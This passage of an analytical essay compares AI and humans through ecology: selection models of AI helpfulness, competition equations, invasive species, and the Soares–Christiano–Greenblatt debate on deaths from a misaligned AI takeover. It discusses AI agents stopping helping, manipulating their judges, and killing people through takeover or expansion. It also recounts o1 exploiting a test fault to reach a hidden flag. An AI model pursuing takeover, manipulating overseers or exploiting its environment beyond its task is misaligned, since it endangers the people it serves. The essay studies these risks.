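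Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. One reason is that nobody knows the shock probability, p, because there is no record of failures that match their definition of a shock. To see how demanding the conditions are, they drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, including shock probabilities from 0.001 to 0.05 and costs of helping from 0.02 to 0.50, with no self-repair and no limit on exposure. The helpful share exceeded what people required in 2.4% of the draws. Adding a 20% reward in ordinary cycles raised this to 36.4%. When they instead made the ranges for shocks, cost, accuracy and required share all more favourable, it rose to 99.7%. The result depends heavily on the ranges, and none of these percentages is a probability of survival.

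The assumption that copies act independently is important because a lineage can insure itself with a fifth of its copies only if some help while the others don't. But copies of one model are alike and might all do the same thing. Lo and Zhao work out this case in an appendix and find that selection then favours either full helpfulness or none. Putting p = 0.02 and c = 0.10 into their formula, with perfect targeting, gives full helpfulness only if hA/hH is below about 0.006, compared with the earlier limit of 0.204. With no self-repair, people would need to be more than 99.4% accurate. So if its copies acted together, a wholly dependent lineage would be much more helpful if people judged it almost perfectly, and useless to them otherwise.

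Lo and Zhao also simplify human population growth. Their equation assumes that helpful activity speeds it up and unhelpful activity slows it, but they don't model how this would happen in an economy. In practice, richer countries tend to have lower birth rates, so help that improved people's lives might not increase their numbers. The equation also leaves out how well people live and whether they keep control. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real people would respond through institutions, which are more complicated than the model's two types of people.

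Natural selection may also be the wrong mechanism. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Today's AI is much closer to the breeder scenario, since companies decide which models to develop further and how many copies to run. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied to them in July 2026 in *Domesticated, not feral*, according to *Is evolvable AI a threat?* on the blog prior probability. If Boudry is right, what companies choose to build and sell currently matters more than who gets repaired after a failure.

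Selection can also be slow. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, populations that began with mostly helpful AIs took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to the share of helpful AIs that selection favoured. That is 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries. AI might evolve faster than this because, as the Hungarian research network HUN-REN points out, AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design.

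An AI agent that could plan could stop helping people, or build up its own means of repair, without waiting for selection. Lo and Zhao say their model leaves out this kind of foresight, along with attempts to influence the people who judge AI behaviour. But planning could also help people. In the model, a lineage that makes people healthier or more numerous shares the benefit with its rivals. An agent with no rivals would not have to share it, and so would have a better reason to look after people for as long as it relied on them.

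### Mutualism with a regulator

Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) treats governance as the deciding factor. Its simulations track four quantities: human viability, AI development, the strength of governance and the level of conflict. In the model, human viability and AI development increase each other, governance reduces conflict, and an imbalance between humans and AI increases it.

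Chakraborty ran the model from 1,225 starting points, combining 35 levels of AI development with 35 levels of governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a stagnant state in which neither side gained much. (The resemblance to Lo and Zhao's 52% is a coincidence, because their figure counts sequences of shocks from a single starting point.) The initial level of AI development mattered most. Low and moderate levels led to coexistence under most levels of governance, and high levels led to domination.

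In a separate comparison, Chakraborty scored each outcome on an index of coexistence. Moderate governance scored 0.991, no governance 0.320 and very strong governance 0.352. The low score for very strong governance results partly from the index's design, which counts AI development as a good in itself. Any rule that holds AI back therefore lowers the score, whatever its effect on people.

A deeper problem with the full mathematical version is that it defines a single measure that rewards safety, mutual benefit and reversibility, and assumes that society as a whole always moves to increase it. This rules out an AI agent that gains by making people worse off. The paper fairly describes its simulations as tests of internal consistency, not measurements of real societies. They show that coexistence can depend on where the parties start, but they can't establish that governance would produce it.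 Lo and Zhao's model is more informative on this point, because its lineages help only when helping leaves them with more copies.

### Joined in one individual

A much closer bond between humans and AI would remove the rivalry that undermines help in Lo and Zhao's model. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed such a bond in a 2025 opinion article, whose opening Bownds (2025) reproduces in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. They start from major evolutionary transitions, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger individual. Animals evolved from single cells this way, and insect colonies from solitary insects. Their main example is the complex cell, which began when two kinds of microbe joined.

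Unlike Lo and Zhao's competing lineages, the AI in this model spreads through a society's institutions and does not reproduce. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the article, explains that people might supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information. Each society and its AI would then compete as a unit. If such an AI could persist only through its own people, it would lose by harming them, and no rival lineages would share the benefit when it helped them.

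Rainey has since set stricter conditions. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he argues that an AI that merely persists, however influential, would change how people evolve without forming a new individual with them. To form one, people and AI would have to reproduce as a unit. He describes two ways this might happen. AI lineages that reproduce on their own might become tied to people. The partners' interests could then conflict, and each side would need ways to police the other or choose a different partner. Lo and Zhao model a similar situation. Alternatively, people might inherit AI, for example if every child received a system derived from the ones their parents had used.

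Rainey also gives an example of something that arose within a lineage and came to harm it. Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial cancer that began in one animal's cells and now spreads between animals as its own lineage. The cancer needs devils to survive but only harms them.

Even a successful union with AI might leave people in a poor position. One of the two microbes in the first complex cells gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's place, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, and in the Max Planck Institute's summary he calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more stable organisms.

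Both biologists are speculating, and they disagree mostly about how much the loss of control matters. The stability Hochberg mentions is that of the larger individual, which could be stable while treating its human parts badly. Rainey suggests that companies might be an early case. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system that others could copy, the copy could start a similar firm with new staff. Competition would then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would probably hire, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

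## Invasive species and competition for the same niche

An agent that needed nothing from people could still destroy them by using up what they live on. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer to compare AI to invasive species rather than predators. A niche is the set of resources and conditions a species lives on, and a predator's niche differs from its prey's. A lynx eats hares and hares eat plants, so the lynx doesn't compete with hares for food. AI companies, however, are building systems to do what people have traditionally done, so on this view AI is moving into the human niche by design.

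An invasive species is one that people have brought to a new region, where it spreads and does harm. Bengio and colleagues reason that when an invader has large structural advantages, the native species tends to end up in "a diminished role, if it survives at all". Decline and extinction are very different outcomes, and ecologists know a good deal about when competition leads to each.

### The competition equations

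Besides their predator–prey equations, Lotka and Volterra worked out a pair for two species that compete. Let N1 be the number of the weaker species and N2 the number of its rival:

dN1/dt = r1·N1·[1 − (N1 + α12·N2)/K1]

dN2/dt = r2·N2·[1 − (N2 + α21·N1)/K2]

K is the carrying capacity, the number of a species that the habitat supports when the other is absent, and r is the species' growth rate when it is rare and has no competition. The symbol α12 is how much one rival uses compared with one member of the weaker species. If a sheep eats as much grass as ten rabbits, α12 is 10 for rabbits facing sheep, and α21 is 0.1 for sheep facing rabbits. A species' population stops growing when its own numbers, plus the other species' numbers multiplied by the relevant α, reach its carrying capacity.

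To find out whether the weaker species can persist, suppose that only a few of its members remain and the rival has filled the habitat. N1 is then close to zero and N2 equals K2, so the weaker species grows at a rate of r1(1 − α12·K2/K1) per head. That rate is above zero only if

α12 < K1/K2

If an island could support either 1,000 members of a weaker native species or 10,000 members of a rival species, K1/K2 is 0.1. The natives then persist only if each rival uses less than a tenth of the resources a native uses. If each rival uses a twentieth, 10,000 rivals use what 500 natives would need, leaving enough for up to 500 natives. If each uses a fifth, 10,000 rivals use what 2,000 natives would need, which is twice the number the island can support, so the natives die out.

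Each rival in this example uses few resources, but that doesn't save the natives, because there are so many rivals. Rearranged, the condition is α12·K2 < K1, which means that the full rival population, converted into an equivalent number of natives, must be smaller than the number of natives the habitat can support. This version is easier to apply to AI, because nobody has settled what one unit of AI is. Counting chips instead of data centres makes K2 larger and α12 smaller by the same factor, so the product stays the same. For AI, the condition is that AI at its full extent would still leave people some of what they need.

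Even if AI left people some resources, it might not leave many. Suppose the Earth could support eight billion people without AI, and AI at its full extent took 99% of the resources they needed. If people took almost nothing from AI in return, then under the equations humanity would survive indefinitely, but with only 80 million people, 1% of what the Earth could otherwise support.

### Exclusion and coexistence

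The rival has a matching condition, α21 < K2/K1. If both conditions hold, the two species coexist. If only one holds, the species that meets it displaces the other. If neither holds, whichever species has a large enough head start displaces the other.

Suppose that sheep and rabbits eat the same grass in the same way. A rabbit eats a tenth of what a sheep eats, so α21 is 1/α12. Substituting this into the sheep's condition gives α12 > K1/K2, the opposite of the rabbits' condition. The two conditions can't both be true, so one species dies out unless the two are perfectly matched. This is competitive exclusion, the principle that two species limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. Gause, whose *Didinium* ate all their prey, also grew two kinds of *Paramecium* together on the same bacteria, and one displaced the other.

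The principle applies only when the same resource limits both species and they take it in the same way from the same places. Conditions must also stay steady for long enough, and no predator, disease or storm can keep the stronger competitor too scarce to use up the resource. When two species are closely matched, exclusion can take so long that conditions change before it is complete.

Most competitors in nature break at least one of these conditions. They may eat different foods, or the same food in different places. Gause later found two kinds of *Paramecium* that could share a tube because one fed in the open liquid and the other near the bottom. Desert flowers can share ground if some grow best in wet years and others in dry ones. In each case, members of a species compete more with one another than with the other species. This keeps both α's low enough for both conditions to hold, even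 if one species is much more numerous.

### What people and AI would both use

Ecologists measure competition between two species by the resources both use up, and species can do the same job without using up the same resources. A translation program does a translator's work but doesn't consume the translator's food. The translator loses pay, which is how most people get food, housing and power. Bengio and colleagues infer directly from AI doing human work that AI would occupy the human niche. That inference is sound only if people who lose their work also lose their claim on resources, which depends on ownership, taxes and law as well as on what AI can do.

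Energy is the clearest example of a physical resource that people and machines both need. Homes and data centres draw on the same grids, and sunlight that falls on a solar panel can't grow wheat. Solar panels and crops also compete for land, though machines could use deserts and other places where few people live. Houses and computers both contain metals such as copper, but people and machines can recycle these, unlike the energy they use.

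People also need some things that machines don't. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article, gives oxygen and organic food as examples, and suggests that people might persuade machines to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to humans. Oxygen is a fair example, but food is a weaker one because growing wheat takes land, water and sunlight, which machines might also use. People could therefore go hungry even if an AI had no use for their food.

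Competition between AI and people would therefore depend heavily on how large AI became and where it grew. An AI economy that grew tenfold in space might take no more from people, because K2 would rise while the average α12 fell. If it grew tenfold on the Earth's surface, it would probably run into the same limits on land and energy as people do. K is fixed in the equations, but a capable agent would try to raise its own K, and might also raise people's by finding cheaper energy.

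### What introduced species have done to natives

Biological invasions offer evidence of which outcomes allowed by the equations usually happen. The fullest survey comes from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 37,000 species have established themselves in new regions through human activity. Researchers have documented harm from about 3,500 of them, although nobody has studied the effects of many others.

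Roy and colleagues report that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only known cause of 16%. Of the extinctions in which invasive species were a major cause, 90% happened on islands.

The 60% may overstate the role of invaders in extinctions. The summary's figures come from a chapter by Bacher, Galil and colleagues, *Impacts of invasive alien species on nature, nature's contributions to people*, which draws on the Red List, the main international record of threatened and extinct species. The Red List names invaders as one cause of 327 extinctions, and the chapter treats them as a significant cause in 186. Since 186 is 57% of 327, the 60% could be a share of only the extinctions in which invaders had some part. Their share of all extinctions would then be lower. Hunting, farming or other human use had also harmed most of the species that invaders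 helped drive extinct.

These figures combine all the ways an invader can do harm, not just competition. In the studies IPBES reviewed, the most common mechanism was a change to the ecosystem itself, such as its soil or water, at 27%. Competition was second at 24%, ahead of predation at 18% and grazing or other plant-eating at 12%.

The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reviewed all the documented vertebrate extinctions that researchers had linked to invasive species. Introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats had caused four fifths of them, The New York Times (2008) reported, and there was little sign that competition from newcomers had caused any. Sax acknowledged that this conflicted with traditional ideas in ecology. If a habitat had a fixed number of niches and all were full, each successful newcomer would have to push out a resident.

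Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, had similarly concluded from both theory and data that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction for long-established residents, compared with habitat loss and interactions between levels of the food chain, such as predation and disease. He found this to be the case worldwide, across a group of linked communities and even within most single communities.

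Competitors look somewhat more harmful when local extinctions are counted. Bacher and colleagues count 1,215 cases in which an invader wiped out a native population in one area. Introduced vertebrates caused 619 of these, invertebrates 394, plants 187 and microbes 15. Few plants eat other organisms, so most of the 187 populations presumably died out because of competition or changes in their habitat. In the sea, plants caused about a third of the local extinctions. Competitors can evidently eliminate a native species from a particular place, but they seldom drive it extinct everywhere.

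Sax explains the difference by saying that a predator that can eat something "can eat it everywhere it lives". But a competitor has to be better at using the resource everywhere, and often part of the habitat suits the native better. On Pacific islands, for example, competition between geckos has changed their numbers and pushed some out of certain habitats, while introduced mongooses have driven some lizards extinct. Competition is more dangerous when the two species are closely related or the native has only a small area to live in.

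### What this does to the comparison

Some invaders are also predators, so the contrast Bengio and colleagues draw between the two is less clear than they suggest. The brown tree snake on Guam was both, and so was the Nile perch, which began wiping out native fish after people put it into Lake Victoria in 1954. Many of the best-known invasions are frightening because the invader ate the native species. If AI resembles an invader because it does human work, the relevant cases are introduced competitors, which have caused far fewer extinctions than introduced predators. Estimates that use invasions as a base rate also mix predators with competitors. Freitas-Groff, for instance, includes the effect of invasive mammals on island birds, and those mammals are largely predators such as cats and rats.

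The evidence therefore supports the first half of the warning, that natives end up with a diminished role, much better than the second half. Even a native plant confined to poor soil counts as a survivor in all these figures, so a diminished role could still be very bad.

The record of invasive competitors should reassure people only to the extent that what protects native species would also protect people. Bacher and colleagues find that the species most at risk are those with small ranges whose borders can't move. People live on every continent and in almost every climate, so their range is much larger than that of a bird on one island, but the Earth is itself such a range for them. A native plant survives on poor soil because the invader does worse there. An AI that could design equipment for each environment might not do worse anywhere, though it would still need enough reason to spend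 resources on using poor environments.

Another reason for caution is that an AI agent could do more than compete. Grey squirrels can't decide to get rid of red squirrels, but an agent that can plan could act directly against people who were in its way. Sax and Gaines's count would then be a poor guide, because it separates animals that compete from animals that kill, and the agent could do both.

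### Rivals that people plant

Competition may also drive species extinct too slowly for the extinctions to have been recorded yet. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, start from fossil evidence that whole groups of species moved to new continents and caused few, if any, extinctions through competition. They explain this by the trade-offs that species face. A plant that puts more resources into seeds has fewer left to compete for light and soil, so weak competitors survive by reaching empty ground first. A new species that faces the same trade-offs can live among the residents without displacing them. Catford and her co-authors examine what happens when human help frees a new species from these trade-offs.

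Their equation can be illustrated with two plants that share a field of many small patches. Suppose 5% of each plant's patches fall empty every year. The stronger competitor can take over any patch that the weaker one holds, but it spreads slowly. Each of its patches would produce 0.1 new ones a year if the whole field were open to it. It settles at half the field, where each patch produces 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 new ones a year, enough to replace the 5% that fall empty.

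The weaker plant can use only the other half, and it also loses 5% of its patches a year to the stronger plant. Its total losses are 10% a year, so it survives if it spreads more than twice as fast as its rival. For example, it persists at a spreading rate of 0.25 per patch.

Now suppose gardeners also sow the stronger plant on 1% of the field every year. The stronger plant's share rises from 50% to about 57%. The weaker plant now loses 11.7% of its patches a year and gains at most 10.6%, so it is heading for extinction. But once it is rare, its numbers take about 63 years to halve, so someone who surveyed the field after 20 years would probably record two species coexisting.

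Ecologists speak of an extinction debt when the cause of an extinction is already at work but the extinction comes later. In simulations with 20 species, Catford and colleagues made the tenth-best competitor the invader by supplying it with seed from outside. At supply rates of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, the invader eventually eliminated three, five and seven of the ten weaker species, respectively. The nine stronger competitors were unharmed, and the species most like the invader in their ability to spread suffered most. Raising the death rate of all 20 species, as fires or mowing might do, generally led to more extinctions.

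Newcomers can also benefit from leaving their natural enemies behind. Catford and colleagues cite a comparison of 473 European plant species that have spread in the United States. On average, 84% fewer kinds of fungus and 24% fewer kinds of virus infect each species there than in Europe. In the model, a lower death rate has much the same effect as extra seed.

This model describes what could happen, and the paper notes that most introduced species never become dominant or displace natives. Still, cultivated plants are probably a better comparison for AI than stowaway snakes. Companies build AI systems and supply their chips and power, so the number of systems doesn't depend only on the resources earlier systems could obtain themselves. AI may also escape the trade-off that protects weak competitors. A plant can't easily be both the best competitor and the fastest to spread, but software that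 outperforms people at a task can also be copied much faster than a person can be raised and trained.

The comparison also has a hopeful side. When the outside supply of seed in the model was temporary, native species became scarcer for many generations, but most could eventually recover, although an accident might wipe them out while they were scarce. Like gardeners who can stop sowing, people can cut off the supply of chips and power to AI systems for as long as they control it. Once AI systems can make their own chips and power, it would be too late for this to work.

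### Old niches beside new ones

New ways of life often evolve without displacing old ones, which is a more hopeful precedent. Scientific American points out that bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted after animals and plants evolved. Some still live much as they did before, and others benefited by moving into animals' guts. Large, complex organisms created new niches, such as burrowing through sediment on the sea floor, without removing the old ones. By analogy, AI might fill niches that people never could and leave the human niche alone.

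The survival of bacteria alongside whales is good evidence that a more capable newcomer doesn't have to replace what came before. It does less to answer Bengio and colleagues, who worry that AI companies are aiming for the niche humans already occupy. Animals never took over the work of bacteria, which break down dead matter and keep nutrients in circulation, and they couldn't live without it. A closer parallel for AI would be a new organism that did the same work faster and on less food. The fact that bacteria live alongside animals gives little idea of how they would fare against such an organism.

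The same article also describes how people might lose their place even if machines had no direct use for it. Imagine two countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may take over the first, and might eventually dispense with its own people. The two states are competing with each other, and people suffer because supporting them uses resources that could make a state stronger. Even an ecological niche that suited people perfectly would not protect them from this. The article advises people to stay economically relevant, but that would be hard if AI could do every job more cheaply. If both states agreed to set aside a fixed share of their resources for people, the pressure to spend less on them would disappear, as long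 as neither state could gain by breaking the agreement.

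## Indifference: harm as a side effect and the cost of preventing it

An AI agent might harm people simply because it ignored them. Indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to the weaker population. It can be harmless, as with the trout and the dandelions, or very harmful, as with the cattle that trample insects.

### Plankton and rainforests

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez takes the hopeful view in *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*. He argues that powerful agents with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other, and that ignoring is by far the most common relation in nature. People, for example, hardly think about plankton, let alone avoid them or bargain with them. He suggests that plankton intellectuals, if they existed, would be foolish to organise plankton life around the risk of human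 conquest. He thinks the comparison fits AI better the further its abilities exceed human ones.

Brennan-Marquez argues that catastrophes make up a small share of all relations between species, and he expects that share to stay about the same with AI. This is because greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to work with them or keep out of their way.

That reasoning applies to an agent that is deciding what to do about people. An indifferent agent affects people only as a side effect of its other activities, and those activities grow with its abilities. Humans were as indifferent to plankton ten thousand years ago as they are today, but only an industrial society could warm and acidify the oceans that plankton live in. Plankton have withstood this fairly well so far because they breed fast and live throughout the seas, whereas people breed slowly and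 need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures.

Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can be destructive. He cites the rainforest plants and animals that people have harmed without wishing them ill, and calls the resulting extinctions collateral damage. He thinks the harm from an AI would depend on its goal. An AI that wanted to make art or master the board game Go might hardly affect people, while one that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere for an experiment could end civilisation.

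People do a great deal of harm to species they have nothing against. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, ranked the direct causes of biodiversity loss. Changes in the use of land and sea came first, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting, fishing and logging, then climate change, pollution and invasive species. Direct exploitation is the only one of these causes in which people are after the organisms themselves. In the others, the harm is a side effect, as when a farmer ploughs up a meadow to grow a crop or someone burns gas to heat a house. The order is different at sea, where fishing does the most damage, so the main cause of harm there is the pursuit of the organisms rather than indifference to them.

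Counting relations between species hides this, because a species of plankton in mid-ocean counts as much as a forest beetle in the path of a plough, and most species live far from any plough. Whether people would be more like the plankton or the beetle depends largely on whether the agent expanded on Earth.

### What an indifferent agent might use

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people to be harmed as an AI pursues its goals. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he supposes an AI that is truly indifferent to people and can achieve more of its goals with more resources. Living things contain energy it could use. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The sun could supply far more energy, but an AI that built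 a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, would freeze the Earth by blocking its sunlight.

Soares argues that an indifferent superintelligence would use both the asteroids and the Earth, as long as the Earth yielded more energy than the agent spent collecting it. This would hold however the Earth compared with the rest of the solar system. Soares is responding to the common suggestion that a superintelligence could mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone. Soares adds that people might build a rival AI, though an agent that killed them for that reason would be responding to a threat rather than acting out of indifference.

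The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to the essay, thought rapid industrial growth was more likely to kill people by wrecking the climate than by blocking the sun. Rough arithmetic supports him. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts. If machines on the ground generated another 120,000 terawatts by nuclear fusion, the Earth would have to shed twice as much heat, and its temperature would rise by around 50°C. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would go from 20 to 120,000 terawatts in about 13 years.

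### The price of sparing people

Christiano's main complaint was that Soares hadn't asked how much an AI would gain by letting people die. He guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. The energy in living things is negligible, and the main drawback of sparing people is delay, because an AI would have to expand a little more slowly at first to keep the Earth fit for them. Christiano guessed that the delay would be about a month, or hours or days on Soares's view of how fast AI will move.

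An agent would lose very little by waiting a month because there is so much to reach. Space is expanding, so a probe leaving now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach only those galaxies that are currently within about 16.5 billion light-years. That limit shrinks by about one light-year every year, which reduces the reachable volume by about one part in 5.5 billion a year. An agent that wanted as many galaxies as possible would therefore lose about one part in 66 billion by waiting a month.

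If sparing humanity takes so small a share of an AI's resources, even slight care for people would be enough for the AI to do it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, sparing the lives of people they mostly don't care about, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that an AI's preferences will probably be messy too, and that people will matter to its history because they made it. He could see arguments lowering the probability that an AI cares about people at all to 50%, but not to 10%.

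Sparing people would take so few resources that even a slight preference for people to survive, or to be gone, would outweigh them. Christiano still sees several ways AIs might kill people. He thinks they are most likely to do so while fighting one another, when a few days' lead could win one of them a much larger share of everything. A weak AI might also kill many people in order to take over at all, or an AI might want something that people's survival prevents, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre. He considers each of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it doesn't care about people at all.

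### Care for actual people

Soares replied that his essay was only meant to show what an utterly indifferent AI would do, and that the AI's indifference was a separate premise. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubted that actual people would benefit. Humans who set out to preserve nature might well change it deeply to suit their own taste, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that cared about people in the same way might preserve only what Soares calls a facsimile of humanity, which he counts as killing everyone.

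He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where he works, have since developed this answer on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* supposes that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are so numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They argue that an AI's other preferences would shape how it acted on its humanlike ones, so having some humanlike preferences is different from having human values at a low weighting.

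Christiano has answered that ordinary kindness isn't so fragile. He argues that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will usually try something else, and that recognizing that people don't want to die takes little philosophical sophistication. Soares moved slightly toward Christiano's view, coming to think it somewhat more plausible that an AI would keep existing people alive and warp them into something it preferred, instead of killing them.

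Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate survival from living well. Christiano has the stronger argument about survival, because many kinds of care, including rather odd ones, would give an AI some reason to keep people alive. Far fewer kinds, though, would lead it to give people a life they would choose.

The two also disagree about how an AI would come to care. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on itself, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano sees more ways for it to happen by accident. Developers train AI systems to imitate human writing, in which kindness is common, and then reward them for behaviour that people like. This training could lead a system to care about people, but it also gives grounds for Soares's worry, because the system might care about approving messages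 and not about the people who write them.

### A little sunlight

Some people who favour faster AI development argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will have no use for the Earth. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) responds by calculating how much sunlight the Earth needs. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the sun about 150 million kilometres, so it catches (6,400 / 300,000,000)² of the sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI with a Dyson sphere would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, would lose the same share of $170 billion by sending a stranger $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI's abundant energy is no more reason to expect it to spare the Earth than Arnault's wealth is to expect him to send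 the money.

Arnault could easily spend $77 on something, so whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants rather than on his wealth. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people alive, it wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The argument assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects this because a company whose AI settled for a solar panel in the woods would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into another computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a second fault, used it to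 start a new copy of the target and had the copy print the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence that it produces a desire for ever more resources, since the model did nothing beyond its assigned task. Yudkowsky also argues that a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, and that an AI with a hundred different goals probably has at least one that more energy would help it achieve.

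Readers of the essay pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That is 0.06% of his $170 billion, over a million times the share of the Sun's output that an AI would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight. One reader noted that people would only be asking to keep what they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift.

Another reader thought people were overrating their claim to the Earth. In that reader's story, people beg a distant descendant of today's AI models to spare the planet, and it asks why they deserve it more than all the models that came between. It adds that people set aside only some less valuable land for the other primates, as national parks, rather than Africa. Arnault's gifts are similarly weak evidence, because he chose the causes and they do not include strangers who want $77.

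### A small value or a small share

A further objection is that an agent can care slightly about people without giving them a small share of its resources. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that would pay $1 for a person's survival. Air and warmth cost the AI nothing while the Earth is intact, but in an economy that is taking the planet apart, providing them would cost more than the $1 it is willing to pay.

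Christiano's argument works best if an agent sets aside a fixed share of whatever it has, as some people give a tenth of their income to a church. But an agent might instead place a fixed value on people's lives and weigh that against what it would lose by saving them. In an example from a comment on Redwood Research's notes on deaths from takeover, an AI counts killing a person as a loss of 1 and having a star to use as a gain of 1,000. Killing all eight billion people is then as bad for it as losing eight million stars, and the commenter supposes that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them.

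The agent might not slow down for long. The reachable universe contains at least 10²⁰ stars, and waiting a month would put about 1.5 billion of them out of reach. An agent with these preferences would wait about four hours. If it instead set aside a billionth of its resources, it could wait more than five years.

Estimates that protecting a weaker population would take a tiny percentage of an agent's resources are reassuring only if the amount the agent is willing to spend grows in proportion to what it owns. People's spending on others sometimes grows with their wealth and sometimes doesn't. They give larger sums to charity as they get richer, but few would pay a thousand times more to save a stranger's dog because they had become a thousand times wealthier. Nobody knows which of these patterns, if either, an AI would follow.

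### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes, put numbers on these considerations. He estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die, averaged across the possible outcomes, and that there is about a 25% chance that everyone will. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. His count of deaths also includes some cases where a mind keeps running, such as when an AI rewires a person's brain without consent until they are effectively someone else.

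Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone if AIs held all the power and had no motive to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive. They might care about people, or they might expect someone else, such as aliens they meet later, to reward them for keeping people alive.

He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AIs might be impatient, so that a month's delay matters far more to them than the calculation about galaxies implies. They might be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. Or they might never get round to acting on the motive, since people and organisations are bad at acting on minor priorities unrelated to their main business, even when these take very little effort. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70% that the motive exists and is enough.

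Greenblatt sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, and he also allows for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. These adjustments improve the odds a little, and he ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause of death | Large numbers die | Everyone dies |
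|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance | 15% chance |
| An active wish to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing | 8% chance | 4% chance |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | A quarter of people on average | 5% chance |

Greenblatt's figures for an active wish to kill are low because he expects that an AI that thought over its preferences would settle on something less specific than the fate of the people who happened to be alive. Training might first give it strong preferences about people, because they feature heavily in the training data.

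He is much less sure about the takeover itself, which he says could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, because it could not otherwise be confident of winning. Failed attempts before a successful takeover could also kill many people. But an AI might need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to limit the killing.

The chances of extinction add up to about 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26% and brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

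The result depends mostly on the 85%. The commenter with the example about stars found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but gave the AIs no more than a 10–15% chance of having even a small motive. This commenter argued that developers who could make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Replacing the 85% with 12% leaves only about a 10% chance that a motive exists and suffices, and so a nearly 90% chance that industrial expansion kills most people. Two people can therefore follow the same steps and reach opposite expectations because they disagree about this one probability, which neither can check.

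### Nearly everyone or nearly no one

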